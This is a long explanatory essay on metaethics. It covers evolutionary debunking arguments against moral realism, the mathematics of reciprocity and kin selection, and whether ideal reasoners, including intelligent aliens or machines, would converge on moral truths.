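1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists believe that some truths about value are independent of everyone's attitudes, so they must say whether selection pushed us towards those truths.
3. If it did not, only an extraordinary coincidence could have made most of our values correct.
4. If it did, this must be because recognising the truths helped our ancestors to reproduce.
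5. But there is a better scientific explanation of our values, which does not mention such truths.
6. So realists must accept either a coincidence or a bad explanation.

Street compares the coincidence to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but nobody should expect it to. A realist may answer that people have been steering, by reflecting on their values for thousands of years. Street replies that people can only test some of their values against others, so if selection distorted most of their values, they are using distorted values to make the corrections.

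She thinks values are better explained as links between situations and useful responses, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and left more descendants as a result, whether or not the feeling was correct. The same explanation covers values that many people now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist who thinks selection favoured moral insight needs a different explanation for that tendency.

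*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a philosophy seminar, identifies a gap in step 4. Selection could have pushed us towards moral truths without favouring anyone for recognising them. Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that ethical behaviour helps people to leave descendants through the features that make it ethical, such as keeping children from harm. The handout adds that Street has not explained why humans evolved moral judgments at all, when simply being motivated to feed their children would have had the same effect.

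### Which naturalists face the dilemma?

Naturalists can reply that if moral facts are natural facts, like facts about cliffs and predators, our ancestors could have evolved to notice them. Street targets only some naturalists, and she thinks this reply merely postpones the problem for them.

Street separates realist from antirealist theories by asking whether the facts about value would change if our attitudes did. Railton identifies a person's nonmoral good with what that person would want to want if fully informed. Suppose that Ann, if fully informed, would want to want a long life. A long life is then part of her good, but it would stop being part of it if her attitudes changed enough. Street counts this theory as antirealist. It escapes her dilemma because, if attitudes help determine what is good, it is no coincidence that the two match.

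Street also denies that a theory is genuinely realist if it permanently fixes the standard of goodness by the attitudes humans actually have, because intelligent bees could fix a standard by their own attitudes in the same way. On a theory she counts as genuinely realist, goodness is identical with the same natural property whatever anyone's attitudes are. If a long life is part of Ann's good on such a theory, it would remain part of her good even if she lost all interest in living.

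Genuinely realist naturalists have to find out which natural property goodness is. Sturgeon and Brink propose to do this by working out the best moral theory, starting from firm judgments such as that Hitler was depraved. Street objects that natural selection has influenced these judgments too, so they may be leading us to the wrong natural property. It is hard to see how knowing which property goodness is could have helped anyone to reproduce.

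Her objection is strong against naturalists who can rely only on their existing moral judgments. Boyd thinks people can also observe whether the things that satisfy human needs support one another. But he must first decide that satisfying human needs is what matters. An intelligent bee could confirm that health and friendship support each other in humans and still see no reason not to kill her brothers.

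Evolution seldom changes a creature's attitudes without also changing its needs. Suppose an intelligent fish laid a million eggs in a pond that could feed only a hundred young. It might be right for the fish to let most of them die. A realist can accept this, because different needs can call for different conduct. The dispute is about whether the moral facts would have been different if only our attitudes had evolved differently. Suppose humans had evolved to feel that there was nothing wrong with torturing captives, even though the captives suffered exactly as they would now. A realist in Street's sense has to say that the torture would still be wrong.

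Maler, in *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, proposes that moral truths are relative to species, because different kinds of creatures have different ends. If Martians could reproduce only by incest, incest would be permissible for them, though murder might be wrong for Martians and humans alike. Maler concludes that evolution has changed which moral truths apply to us and has not distorted our knowledge of them. This resembles the neo-Aristotelian view that goodness is relative to a form of life. People would still have to work out what human ends are, and Maler thinks they can do this by reflecting on their own nature. Street argues that such reflection starts from values that selection has already shaped.

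### Copp's reply and Street's answer

In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp defends a "society-centred" theory of morality. On this theory, the correct moral code for a society is the one that would best enable it to meet its needs, which include cooperation and peace among its members. For example, a rule against killing neighbours is correct because a society whose members killed each other freely could not meet these needs.

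Copp used the theory to answer Street in 2008. People do better at raising children in a peaceful and cooperative society, so selection would have favoured tendencies that help to make societies that way. If Copp is right about morality, those tendencies would also have led people towards roughly correct moral beliefs. According to *Darwinism and Moral Realism*, he calls this a quasi-tracking account and thinks it is compatible with Street's own explanation of our values. On this account, the same facts about social life made certain values both useful and approximately true, so nobody had to survive by noticing moral truths.

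Copp's theory would also let different species agree about morality without living alike. A colony of intelligent bees might need to get rid of its drones before winter, when there is not enough honey for all of them. Humans and bees could both discover that the colony has this need and that human societies do not.

Street called replies like Copp's "trivially question-begging". Copp had assumed what he needed to prove, that morality is about meeting the needs of societies, and then observed that evolution had pushed us towards values that meet those needs. But a mind shaped by the evolution of social animals would probably find that theory of morality attractive whether or not it was true. Street also concluded that Copp's theory was not a realist theory of the kind her dilemma targets.

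Street thinks people could defend the reliability of their eyesight without also begging the question. They can point out that creatures bump into solid objects, eat them and are eaten by them, so those that could detect such objects would have left more descendants. It would be no use to argue only that they can see six chairs, that evolution gave them the ability to see the chairs, and that their eyesight must therefore be reliable. Both arguments rely on what people have learned through their senses, but the first explains why accuracy would have been useful.

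The seminar handout disputes the contrast. Suppose someone finds a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and halfway through it reads that officials checked all such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. This story is no reason to trust the book, however detailed it is. The handout concludes that nobody can show that their most basic faculties are reliable without using them, and that this problem is not special to morality.

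The comparison with eyesight helps Copp less than this suggests. Someone who misjudges the position of a cliff will fall, whatever theory of vision they hold. A society that adopts a bad moral code may also suffer feuds or revolts, but these show that the code was morally mistaken only if morality is about avoiding such things. Copp has shown how people could have evolved to have roughly true moral beliefs if his theory is correct, but he has not given those who doubt the theory a reason to accept it.

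Street's own solution also has difficulty with other species. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own deepest values, so a perfectly consistent Caligula could have reason to torture people. According to the handout, her view explains why people are often right about their own reasons, but not why they are often right about anyone else's. Humans who share an evolutionary history might guess each other's reasons correctly by consulting their own values, but they would usually be wrong if they did the same for intelligent bees.

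### Does moral knowledge need a special defence?

Some realists think Street demands more of moral beliefs than anyone demands of other beliefs. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them in the ordinary way. He does not discuss evolution, but his argument applies to evolutionary challenges such as Street's.

Williamson rejects the argument that we can't know slavery is wrong because we would have approved of it if we had grown up in a society that did. He replies that we would also have believed the earth is flat if we had grown up among flat-earthers, yet we know it is round. On his account, a belief counts as knowledge if people could not easily have been wrong in similar circumstances. Remote possibilities of error do not matter, and the possibility that humans might have evolved like bees is very remote.

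He also denies that moral knowledge requires a mysterious faculty. When people hear the details of a poisoning, they can tell that it was premeditated and that it was wrong, usually without working out either conclusion step by step. In both cases they are using a general ability to recognise instances of a kind, the same one they use to recognise a chair or a rude remark.

Pointing out that humans could not easily have evolved to be like bees does not fully answer Street. Suppose natural selection had, for some reason unrelated to arithmetic, given every human an unshakeable belief that 1,009 is a prime number. The belief is true and nobody could easily have lacked it, but it hardly seems to be knowledge. Williamson can explain why, because he also counts possible errors about similar questions against knowledge. The process that produced the belief might just as well have made people believe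 that 1,007 is prime, when it is 19 times 53. So we still need to know whether the process that produced our moral beliefs could easily have produced false ones, which is what Street was asking.

Williamson's other answer is that the correct interpretation of a word is, roughly, the one on which its users know the most. If so, it is no coincidence that people are often right about what is "wrong", because their use of the word helped determine what it refers to. This is a better reply to the charge of coincidence, but it would apply equally to intelligent bees, whose moral words would refer to whatever the bees knew most about.

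Williamson accepts that some values are local in this way. In his example from *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), a predator judges that catching its prey would be good, and the prey judges that it would be bad. Both are right, because each judges by its own needs, and those needs do not depend on what anyone thinks. Williamson adds that people can try to remove such local elements from their moral thinking, as physicists have removed them from their picture of the world. He does not claim to know how far this could go, but he sees nothing in evolutionary theory that sets a limit.

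Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that such facts would not settle what to do, even if everyone knew them. Like the people of Earth and Moral Twin Earth, humans and bees would still have to decide whose standard to follow. Learning that we ought to follow ours would not help, because we also "ought-twin" to follow the other one, where "ought-twin" is his term for what the other standard requires. Clarke-Doane thinks this is a problem for any theory on which moral judgments state facts.

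### When reciprocity pays

Darwin chose an unusual animal, and selection might give most intelligent creatures values closer to ours. The best evidence for this comes from the mathematics of cooperation. Suppose two creatures meet, and each can give up 1 unit of food to help the other gain 3. The table shows what one of them gains or loses.

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
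| It helps | 2 | −1 |
| It refuses | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each creature does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. If they will never meet again, selection favours refusing.

Now suppose that after each meeting there is a probability *w* that the same two will meet again. They will then meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. A reciprocator helps at the first meeting and afterwards copies what its partner did last time. Two reciprocators help each other at every meeting, so each gains 2/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat, which always refuses, gains 3 from a reciprocator at the first meeting and nothing after that. A reciprocator's partner therefore does better by reciprocating if:

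2/(1 − *w*) > 3, which means that *w* > 1/3

If *w* is 0.9, the pair will meet ten times on average, and the partner can gain 20 by reciprocating but only 3 by cheating. If *w* is 0.2, they will meet 1.25 times on average, and the partner can gain only 2.5 by reciprocating but 3 by cheating. In general, reciprocating can be the better strategy when *w* is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

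The calculation applies to any creatures, whatever their brains, hormones or planet, that meet repeatedly, respond to how their partners behaved last time, and can give help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. We can therefore expect many social species elsewhere to help those who help them. If they also have feelings and language, they may well have something like gratitude and resentment.

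But reciprocity need not evolve even where it would benefit a population. A lone reciprocator among cheats loses 1 unit to each new partner, while the cheats lose nothing by refusing each other. When *w* is 0.9 and creatures meet at random, reciprocators do better than cheats only if they make up more than one eighteenth of the population. Below that level, selection removes them. Two otherwise identical planets could therefore end up with opposite habits because they started with different shares of reciprocators.

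Repeated contact does not ensure fair terms either. Suppose a weak animal helps a strong one at every meeting, but the strong one helps only at every second meeting. The weak animal still gains an average of 0.5 units per meeting, more than it would if all help stopped, while the strong one gains 2.5. If each would respond to any further refusal by never helping again, and they expect to meet often enough, neither gains by breaking the arrangement. Selection can therefore sustain exploitation by the same mechanism that sustains equal exchange.

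### Relatives, clones and strangers

Creatures can also spread their genes by helping relatives, who carry copies of those genes. The biologist W.D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Human full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so with the numbers above, helping a sibling is worth 1.5 and the helper loses 1. Helping a cousin, whose relatedness is one eighth, is worth only 0.375.

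Clones have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours helping a clone whenever the help adds more to the clone's reproduction than it takes from the helper's, even if the helper dies and gets nothing in return. Some aphids live in groups of clones, and in several species some of the young become soldiers that defend the others and never reproduce. Intelligent creatures with this kind of history might have no use for gratitude or for tracking debts. They might think of a person who refused to die for the group much as we think of someone who refuses to feed a child.

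Unrelated creatures that meet only once are at the opposite extreme. If they can learn about each other's past behaviour, reputation can take the place of repeated meetings, because later partners will refuse to help a cheat. Without that information, helping never benefits the helper. Such creatures might still become intelligent, perhaps by hunting difficult prey, but selection would not favour caring about how they treated one another.

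| Conditions | What selection favours, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated partners likely to meet again (*w* above 1/3) | Helping those who help in return, once enough others do so |
| Groups of clones | Helping any member of the group, with or without a return |
| Unrelated strangers who meet once and have no reputations | Refusing to help |

Natural selection works the same way everywhere, but it would produce different values under these three sets of conditions. Agreement between distant species would therefore depend on how similar their social lives were, and even species with similar social lives might agree only about how to treat members of their own group.

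### How often do minds evolve?

Russell Powell looked for regularities of this kind in the history of life. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), he examined the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that if evolution were replayed from an early stage, the results would be completely different. The main evidence against Gould is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. For example, octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image, but their last common ancestor had no such eye.

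Powell argues that complex minds, which perceive objects and act flexibly on what they perceive, evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as bees, and in cephalopods such as octopuses. He cautions that if two lineages inherited the same developmental machinery, their similarity may reflect that inheritance and so would not show that evolution tends to produce the trait everywhere.

His examples make it reasonable to expect minds on other planets with complex animals, but they do not show that those minds would be moral or even social. Most octopuses live alone, and they do not raise their young. Bees live in highly cooperative societies but, as far as we know, make no moral judgments. Humans are the only known species that argues about right and wrong in words, so biologists cannot compare independently evolved cases of moral thought as they can with eyes.

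### Do monkeys object to unequal pay?

A sense of fairness in another species would be better evidence that morality evolves repeatedly. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment with brown capuchin monkeys, which they had trained to exchange a token for food. The monkeys nearly always made the exchange when both received cucumber, but a monkey that saw its partner get a grape, which capuchins prefer, often kept its token or refused the cucumber. This happened even more often when the partner got the grape without exchanging anything.

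Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins dislike inequity. Critics proposed that a monkey that sees a grape simply hopes for one and is disappointed by cucumber, as it might be even with no other monkey present. Researchers later tried similar tests on chimpanzees, dogs, crows and other animals, with mixed results.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 23 of these studies, covering 18 species, Oded Ritov and colleagues found no evidence that animals refuse food because another animal is getting something better. The analysis covers only experiments in which animals accept or reject food, so animals might still show a dislike of inequity in other ways. But the result removes most of the support for the popular claim that monkeys share our sense of fairness.

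Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. Capuchins and humans are both primates, so they could have inherited the same response from a common ancestor. And a monkey that refuses cucumber when its partner gets a grape is objecting to getting less. That objection may be useful in bargaining, but a monkey that believed in fairness would also have some reason to object to getting more.

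### Cooperation and moral truth

Cooperative behaviour does not require moral beliefs. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, known as its clients, but prefers to eat their protective mucus. It bites less when other potential clients are watching. The wrasse acts as if it has a reputation to protect, and this behaviour can be explained without supposing that it thinks cheating clients is wrong.

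Selection could also lead creatures with moral beliefs to agree that people should return favours, whether or not a theory like Copp's is right to count that belief as true. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend a more cautious theory of this kind. They argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and that true moral beliefs helped people deal with each other successfully. In their view, this vindicates only part of moral thought, because moral thought has several evolutionary sources.

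Isserow, in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, doubts that we have the evidence to decide whether morality evolved in a way that undermines moral knowledge. She thinks this uncertainty could itself be a reason for scepticism, since people who can't tell whether the source of a belief is reliable may have to suspend judgment. Hopster argues that Street's challenge depends on which other moral judgments we think we could have made. He concludes that the challenge succeeds against some realist views but not against realism in general.

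Reciprocity covers only part of what most people believe about right and wrong. The cat in Harman's example can't repay anyone for rescuing it or punish anyone for burning it, so the calculation about repeated meetings gives us no reason to expect another species to think burning it is wrong. Yet few moral judgments seem more certain to us. If intelligent clones with no history of trade or friendship outside their own group came to condemn cruelty to unrelated animals, the advantages of cooperation would not easily explain their belief. Their agreement with us would be much better evidence of a common moral truth than agreement about returning favours.

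## Whether ideal reasoning would bring different minds together

When two creatures disagree about values, the reason may be that one of them is ignorant of some fact or has reasoned badly. Philosophers have therefore asked what minds would want or believe if they knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. If such ideal reasoners would agree regardless of their feelings and evolutionary history, the disagreements among actual creatures would matter much less.

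### Railton's ideal advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses an ideal reasoner to explain what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and never makes a mistake about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

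Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, because the two have different needs. Lonnie may need a guidebook, but Lonnie-Plus doesn't because he already knows everything.

Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make clear liquids good for him. The advisor's wishes do not make the liquids good, because the advisor is only responding to those facts. Railton compares the case to radioactive decay. A physicist with complete information might assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay, but she would do so because that is its probability under the laws of physics.

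People can learn about their own good without an ideal advisor. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels terrible. He then notices a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and feels much better the next morning. After several such trips, he starts to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without learning why they help. Railton thinks such trial and error tends to bring people's wants closer to their interests, though it often fails.

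Suppose an alien is ill in the next room, and its body needs milk and cannot tolerate water. A fully informed human and a fully informed alien could agree that water is good for Lonnie and milk is good for the alien. They could agree about every fact of this kind and still want completely different things for themselves. Railton's theory allows for this, because he expects individuals to have similar interests only to the extent that they and their circumstances are similar. He describes the value he is discussing as human value, which exists only because humans do. He also accepts that some people may need rather unappetising things to flourish.

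Railton observes that people tend to become more alike in their desires as they become more alike in their beliefs. But this is a pattern among humans, who already have similar needs and feelings, so it does not show that different kinds of minds would also want the same things if they knew everything. The desires also often come before the beliefs. A woman who wants to be a pilot learns about aircraft, but most people who learned the same facts would not start wanting to fly.

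### Weighing everyone's good equally

Railton builds his account of moral rightness on his account of what is good for each individual. An act is right to the extent that a fully informed judge would approve of it after counting the interests of everyone affected equally. This resembles utilitarianism, but Railton does not assume that each person's good consists in happiness.

Counting interests equally requires a common scale. Suppose a damaged spaceship has enough power to treat either three humans or one alien. Each human would gain 2 units of good and the alien would gain 5, so treating the humans seems better, by 6 to 5. But if a unit on the alien's scale is worth two on the humans' scale, treating the alien does 10 units of good on the humans' scale. The humans and the alien could agree about what would help each patient, and by how much on that patient's own scale, without agreeing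 on how to convert one scale to the other.

Railton's solution is to imagine being each individual in turn and ask which outcome would matter more. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly similar answers. This is plausible when the individuals are all human, since nearly anyone can see that losing a leg matters more than missing a concert, but less plausible when a judge has to compare a human's grief with an alien's distress at being touched. If human and alien judges disagreed even with full information, counting everyone equally would not determine whom to treat.

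Railton also describes how societies could learn about rightness. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group's members tend to become discontented, and their protests create pressure to take those interests into account. He does not claim this always works. Slavery on New World plantations began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Learning is slowest where one group has far more power than another, and some groups, such as children and future generations, cannot organise protests. A species that could easily overpower another would feel little such pressure, so it might never learn what it owed the weaker one.

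### Could anyone be fully informed?

Lonnie-Plus needs to know only a little more than Lonnie to give him good advice about drinks. Advice about how to live would require much more information, and critics doubt that anyone could have it all or that we should trust someone who did.

Don Loeb argued in 1995 that theories like Railton's go wrong by focusing on what information would cause a person to want. Information can change someone's desires without giving any reason for the change. For example, a man who had watched film of every car crash in history might never drive again, even if he had always known exactly how risky driving was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a fully informed person might be suicidally depressed or might have gone mad from learning everything. Such a person would be so unlike us that it is unclear why their advice should bear on our good. The order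 in which an advisor learned the facts might also affect what it ultimately wanted. Railton acknowledged that it was "a big 'if'" to assume that the order makes no difference.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. One problem is that an advisor comparing two lives has to know what each would be like, but some experiences depend on ignorance. A woman who grows up in an isolated religious community, unaware that other people live differently, experiences her life in a way that an advisor who knows about every kind of life cannot.

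Perhaps the advisor could live each life in turn, lose its memory after each one, and recover all the memories at the end. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that even this would help, because the advisor would still have to compare the remembered lives from some point of view. Someone who remembers being both a monk and a gambler needs a temperament of their own to prefer one life to the other. An advisor with a monk's temperament will probably recommend the monk's life.

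The problem is worse for advisors who must compare the lives of different species. Perhaps no possible mind could know both what it is like to be a human and what it is like to be a creature with entirely different senses and emotions.

Railton can reply that the advisor is only a device for describing facts about Lonnie, and that those facts exist even if no advisor could. This is a good reply for dehydration, where doctors can identify the facts without an advisor. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the advisor's wishes don't make certain facts count as Lonnie's good, Railton needs to explain what does.

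### Jackson's mature folk morality

Frank Jackson looked for moral facts by starting from what people already believe about morality. His method, which he developed partly with Philip Pettit, has three steps:

1. Collect the moral claims that people accept on reflection, such as "killing innocent people is usually wrong" and "virtuous people seldom do what is wrong".
2. Replace each moral word with a letter. The two claims become "killing innocent people usually has property *w*" and "people with property *v* seldom do what has property *w*".
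3. Find out which natural properties fit all the claims. Those properties are wrongness, virtue and so on.

Since most moral claims mention other moral ideas, Jackson identifies all the moral properties together. Similarly, if a detective knows that X owed money to Y, that Y was left-handed and that X left the party with Z, she may be able to work out who all three people were without starting from a full description of any of them.

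The moral claims people accept today contradict each other, so no set of properties could fit them all. Jackson therefore relies on "mature folk morality", the opinions people would hold once they had removed the inconsistencies from their own views and settled their differences through discussion. He also uses this idea to answer Moore, arguing that people can sensibly wonder whether pleasure is good because nobody yet knows whether "pleasure is good" will be part of mature folk morality.

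Stephen Yablo objected in 2000 to Jackson's use of the word "mature". Suppose a government silences all dissenters for centuries, until everyone sincerely believes that obedience is the highest virtue. If any final consensus counts as mature, this one would determine what is good. If only a consensus reached through good discussion counts, Jackson has used an evaluative word, "good", to explain what moral words refer to, which he was trying to avoid.

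The method also depends on whose opinions go into the list. Jackson starts with the opinions that make someone a competent participant in moral debate. If an alien's opinions were too different from ours, we might not count it as a participant, and then its disagreement would not affect the result. If we did count it, we would have to wait for humans and aliens to settle their differences.

### Smith on what rational agents would want

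Jackson's theory requires people's moral opinions to converge. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that morality requires convergence in desires. Finlay's *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (2007) discusses Smith as a subjectivist naturalist, although the desires that matter on Smith's theory are those of ideal agents rather than people's actual desires.

According to Smith, people have a reason to do something if their fully rational selves would want them to do it. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they deliberate well, which includes making their desires fit together. For instance, a man who wants his own children and his neighbour's children to be safe on the roads might come to want all children to be safe, because this general desire makes better sense of the particular ones.

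Bernard Williams also connected reasons with sound deliberation, but he thought the outcome depended on the desires each person started with. Smith thought this conflicts with our ordinary idea of a reason. If one person says there is a reason to free a slave and another says there is none, they contradict each other and aren't just reporting where their own deliberations would lead. Smith concluded that claims about reasons can be true only if all fully rational agents would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.

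This does not mean that everyone should live the same way, because people's tastes can be part of their circumstances. A woman who likes wine has a reason to go to a wine bar, and a man who prefers beer may have none. But fully rational agents would all agree that she should go and he need not.

Smith found some evidence for convergence in the history of moral argument. People once disagreed deeply about slavery, women's rights and democracy, and argument helped settle much of this disagreement. He therefore thought that a criminal who sees no reason to care about his victims and is unmoved by everyone else's arguments is guilty of intellectual arrogance.

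The historical evidence only weakly supports a claim about all rational agents. Wealth, trade and foreign pressure also helped to change people's views, and even where argument succeeded, it succeeded among humans. An argument against slavery may work by getting the listener to imagine being a slave. A creature that could imagine this perfectly well but felt no sympathy might find nothing in the argument to change its desires. Such a creature would be arrogant only if it had made a mistake, and Smith needs to show that it had.

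Smith later tried to show this in a 2013 essay, where he argued that some desires are part of being an ideal agent. To reason well over time, an agent has to rely on its future self not to interfere with its reasoning, so it must want not to interfere with reasoning and to help protect it. He then argued that an ideal agent would extend this concern to everyone, since there is no relevant difference between its future self and other rational agents. This step is the weakest part of the argument, because an alien with a long-term project needs its future self to continue it but may not need anything from us.

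### If ideal reasoners would disagree

Railton, Jackson and Smith each need a different kind of agreement, and their theories have different consequences if ideal reasoners would not reach it.

| Philosopher | What would have to agree | What follows if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | Comparisons between one individual's good and another's | Each individual still has a good, but there may be no fact about what is right when their interests conflict. |
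| Jackson | Moral opinions after reflection and discussion | Moral truth is relative to the groups that do agree. |
| Smith | What fully rational agents want done | There are no moral facts. |

Jackson admits that he can only hope for convergence, and concedes that relativism follows if it doesn't happen. His theory could still hold if species disagreed permanently. Humans might settle on one mature morality and aliens on another, and each species could discover moral truths of its own. But the two would be talking about different properties, as the inhabitants of Earth and Moral Twin Earth do on the causal theory.

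Smith's theory is stricter. If even one fully rational agent would want something different done in the same circumstances, then there is no reason, in Smith's sense, to do what the others want. A critic therefore needs to show only that one such dissenter is possible, not that ideal reasoners would disagree widely.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Sharon Street thinks there could be many such dissenters, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an imaginary version of the emperor Caligula whose highest aim is to make others suffer. He has no false beliefs, his values do not conflict, and he has thought carefully about what they imply. Another, borrowed from John Rawls, is a man who wants only to count the blades of grass in city squares.

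Most people readily accept that counting blades of grass could be good for someone who wants nothing else. Street extends this to Caligula, who on her view has no reason not to torture people. We still have excellent reasons to stop him, because our reasons depend on our own values. Making his desires fit together would not change his mind, because a single desire that everyone suffer is as unified as a single desire that everyone be happy.

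This case is hard to judge because we tend to picture a human being. A human who tortured people would probably also want friends or feel occasional pity, and these attitudes might give him reasons to stop. The Caligula in the example has no such attitudes, so he would be more like an alien than like the real emperor.

Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational even if they are consistent and well informed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt just as much. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone else. Parfit thought the man obviously has a reason to choose the mild pain.

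Street replied that the details of the case matter. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her response to the version in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, which makes him a poor example of a coherent agent, so the case does not show that coherent agents can have irrational desires.

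Suppose instead that the man doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while feeling it. He would then resemble a patient with pain asymbolia, and it would no longer be obvious that he has a reason to avoid the operation. Parfit's judgment is most persuasive in a third version, in which the man hates the pain while it lasts but still endorses his policy of ignoring Tuesdays. His policy is consistent, and he suffers terribly because of it. Street can say that his hatred of the pain gives him a reason to avoid it at the time, but she has more difficulty explaining why he should have acted on Monday to avoid it.

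Parfit hoped that ideal conditions would produce agreement. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about reasons and morality if they:

- knew all the relevant non-normative facts
- used the same normative concepts
- understood and carefully considered the relevant arguments
- were free from distorting influences

He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories (Kantian, social contract and consequentialist) support the same principles. He compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

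Parfit, a non-naturalist, accepted that his own view was at risk. He thought that if we had good reason to expect deep disagreement even in ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that people can recognise moral truths by intuition at all.

Parfit and Street disagree about whether a fully informed and consistent mind can still be wrong about what matters. Parfit thinks it can, because the nature of agony gives anyone who will suffer it a reason to avoid it, whatever else they care about. Street holds that things matter only from the standpoint of someone who already values something, so she thinks such a mind cannot be wrong. The case of Caligula cannot settle the question, because Parfit would say he has overlooked a reason and Street would deny that he has that reason.

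Parfit's conditions raise a related difficulty. If Caligula still disagreed, Parfit could say that something must have distorted Caligula's thinking. This is fair if we can identify the distortion independently, as we can when a slaveholder profits from slavery. But if Caligula's disagreement is the only sign of distortion, the claim that everyone would agree in ideal conditions becomes trivial.

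### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Railton thinks that even complete agreement about moral facts might leave some people unmoved. He develops Hume's example of the sensible knave, who breaks promises and steals whenever it benefits him. The knave understands what justice is, can tell just institutions from those that only seem just, and uses this knowledge in his schemes. He admits that his attitude is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton accepts that the knave may have no reason to be just, but denies that this exempts the knave from moral requirements.

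Railton compares moral requirements to logical ones. Contradictory beliefs are a logical fault even if the contradiction is trivial and the person has no good reason to spend years searching old memories for it. Similarly, the knave's conduct is unjust even if he has no reason to change it.

Smith closes this gap between belief and motivation. If the knave believes that his fully rational self would want him to keep his promises, but he has no desire to keep them, his attitudes do not fit together and he is irrational by his own standards. Fully rational agents would therefore want to do what they believed was right. But Smith can say this only because, on his view, moral facts exist only if fully rational agents would agree in their desires. Different minds could more easily agree about moral facts as Railton defines them, but those facts are less certain to affect what they do.

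According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine would discover the moral truth and abandon any goal that conflicted with it, as some people hope. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a machine that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether the switch would lead to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its original goal. For moral knowledge to change that goal, Häggström argues, there must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. The last condition is much stronger than ordinary motivational internalism,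 which requires only some motivation. Someone who gave the first condition a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the earlier ones held, would give all three together a 12.5% chance. Häggström is sceptical of the combination, but he concedes that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which might be impossible if all three conditions held.

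Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful about discovery. She compares moral truths to theorems, which humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all prove. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and machines will agree about them. She distinguishes recognising an obligation from being forced to fulfil it, so a machine could know what was right and still do wrong. Moral agreement between current language models is not independent evidence for her view. She notes that these models absorb human norms from human writing and that developers then reward them for cooperative answers. Models that all condemn cruelty could therefore be repeating what people have written.

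### Why nobody can check directly

No ideal reasoners exist for us to consult, and to predict their answers from a theory of how minds work, we must first decide what counts as ideal. Someone as cruel as Caligula may qualify if reasoners only have to be informed and consistent. But if we also require sympathy or sensitivity to moral reasons, we are choosing the reasoners partly because they agree with us.

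If Caligula is possible, then information and consistency do not guarantee agreement about morality, though arguments can still show what follows from a given standard. But being able to describe him does not prove that he is possible. A person can seem to imagine a mathematician finding the largest prime number, yet Euclid proved that there is no such number. In his later argument, Smith tries to find a similar contradiction in Caligula, but so far no argument of this kind has persuaded most philosophers. Even if Caligula is possible, we would not know from this how common such minds are, and nearly all well-informed minds might still agree.

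People who know more than most, or have thought longer about moral questions, provide indirect evidence. Professional philosophers know the main arguments for consequentialism, duty-based theories and virtue ethics, but in the 2020 PhilPapers survey each view attracted roughly a third of respondents. This suggests that knowing the arguments does not soon produce agreement about moral theory. But philosophers may agree about most practical questions while disagreeing about theory, and they are far from fully informed.

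In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend, gave them balanced information about political proposals, and had the voters discuss them in small groups. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Better information and discussion can therefore reduce disagreement, at least for a while. But many of the disagreements were about what the proposals would do, and participants who learned that a policy would cost less than they had feared could change their minds about it without changing their values.
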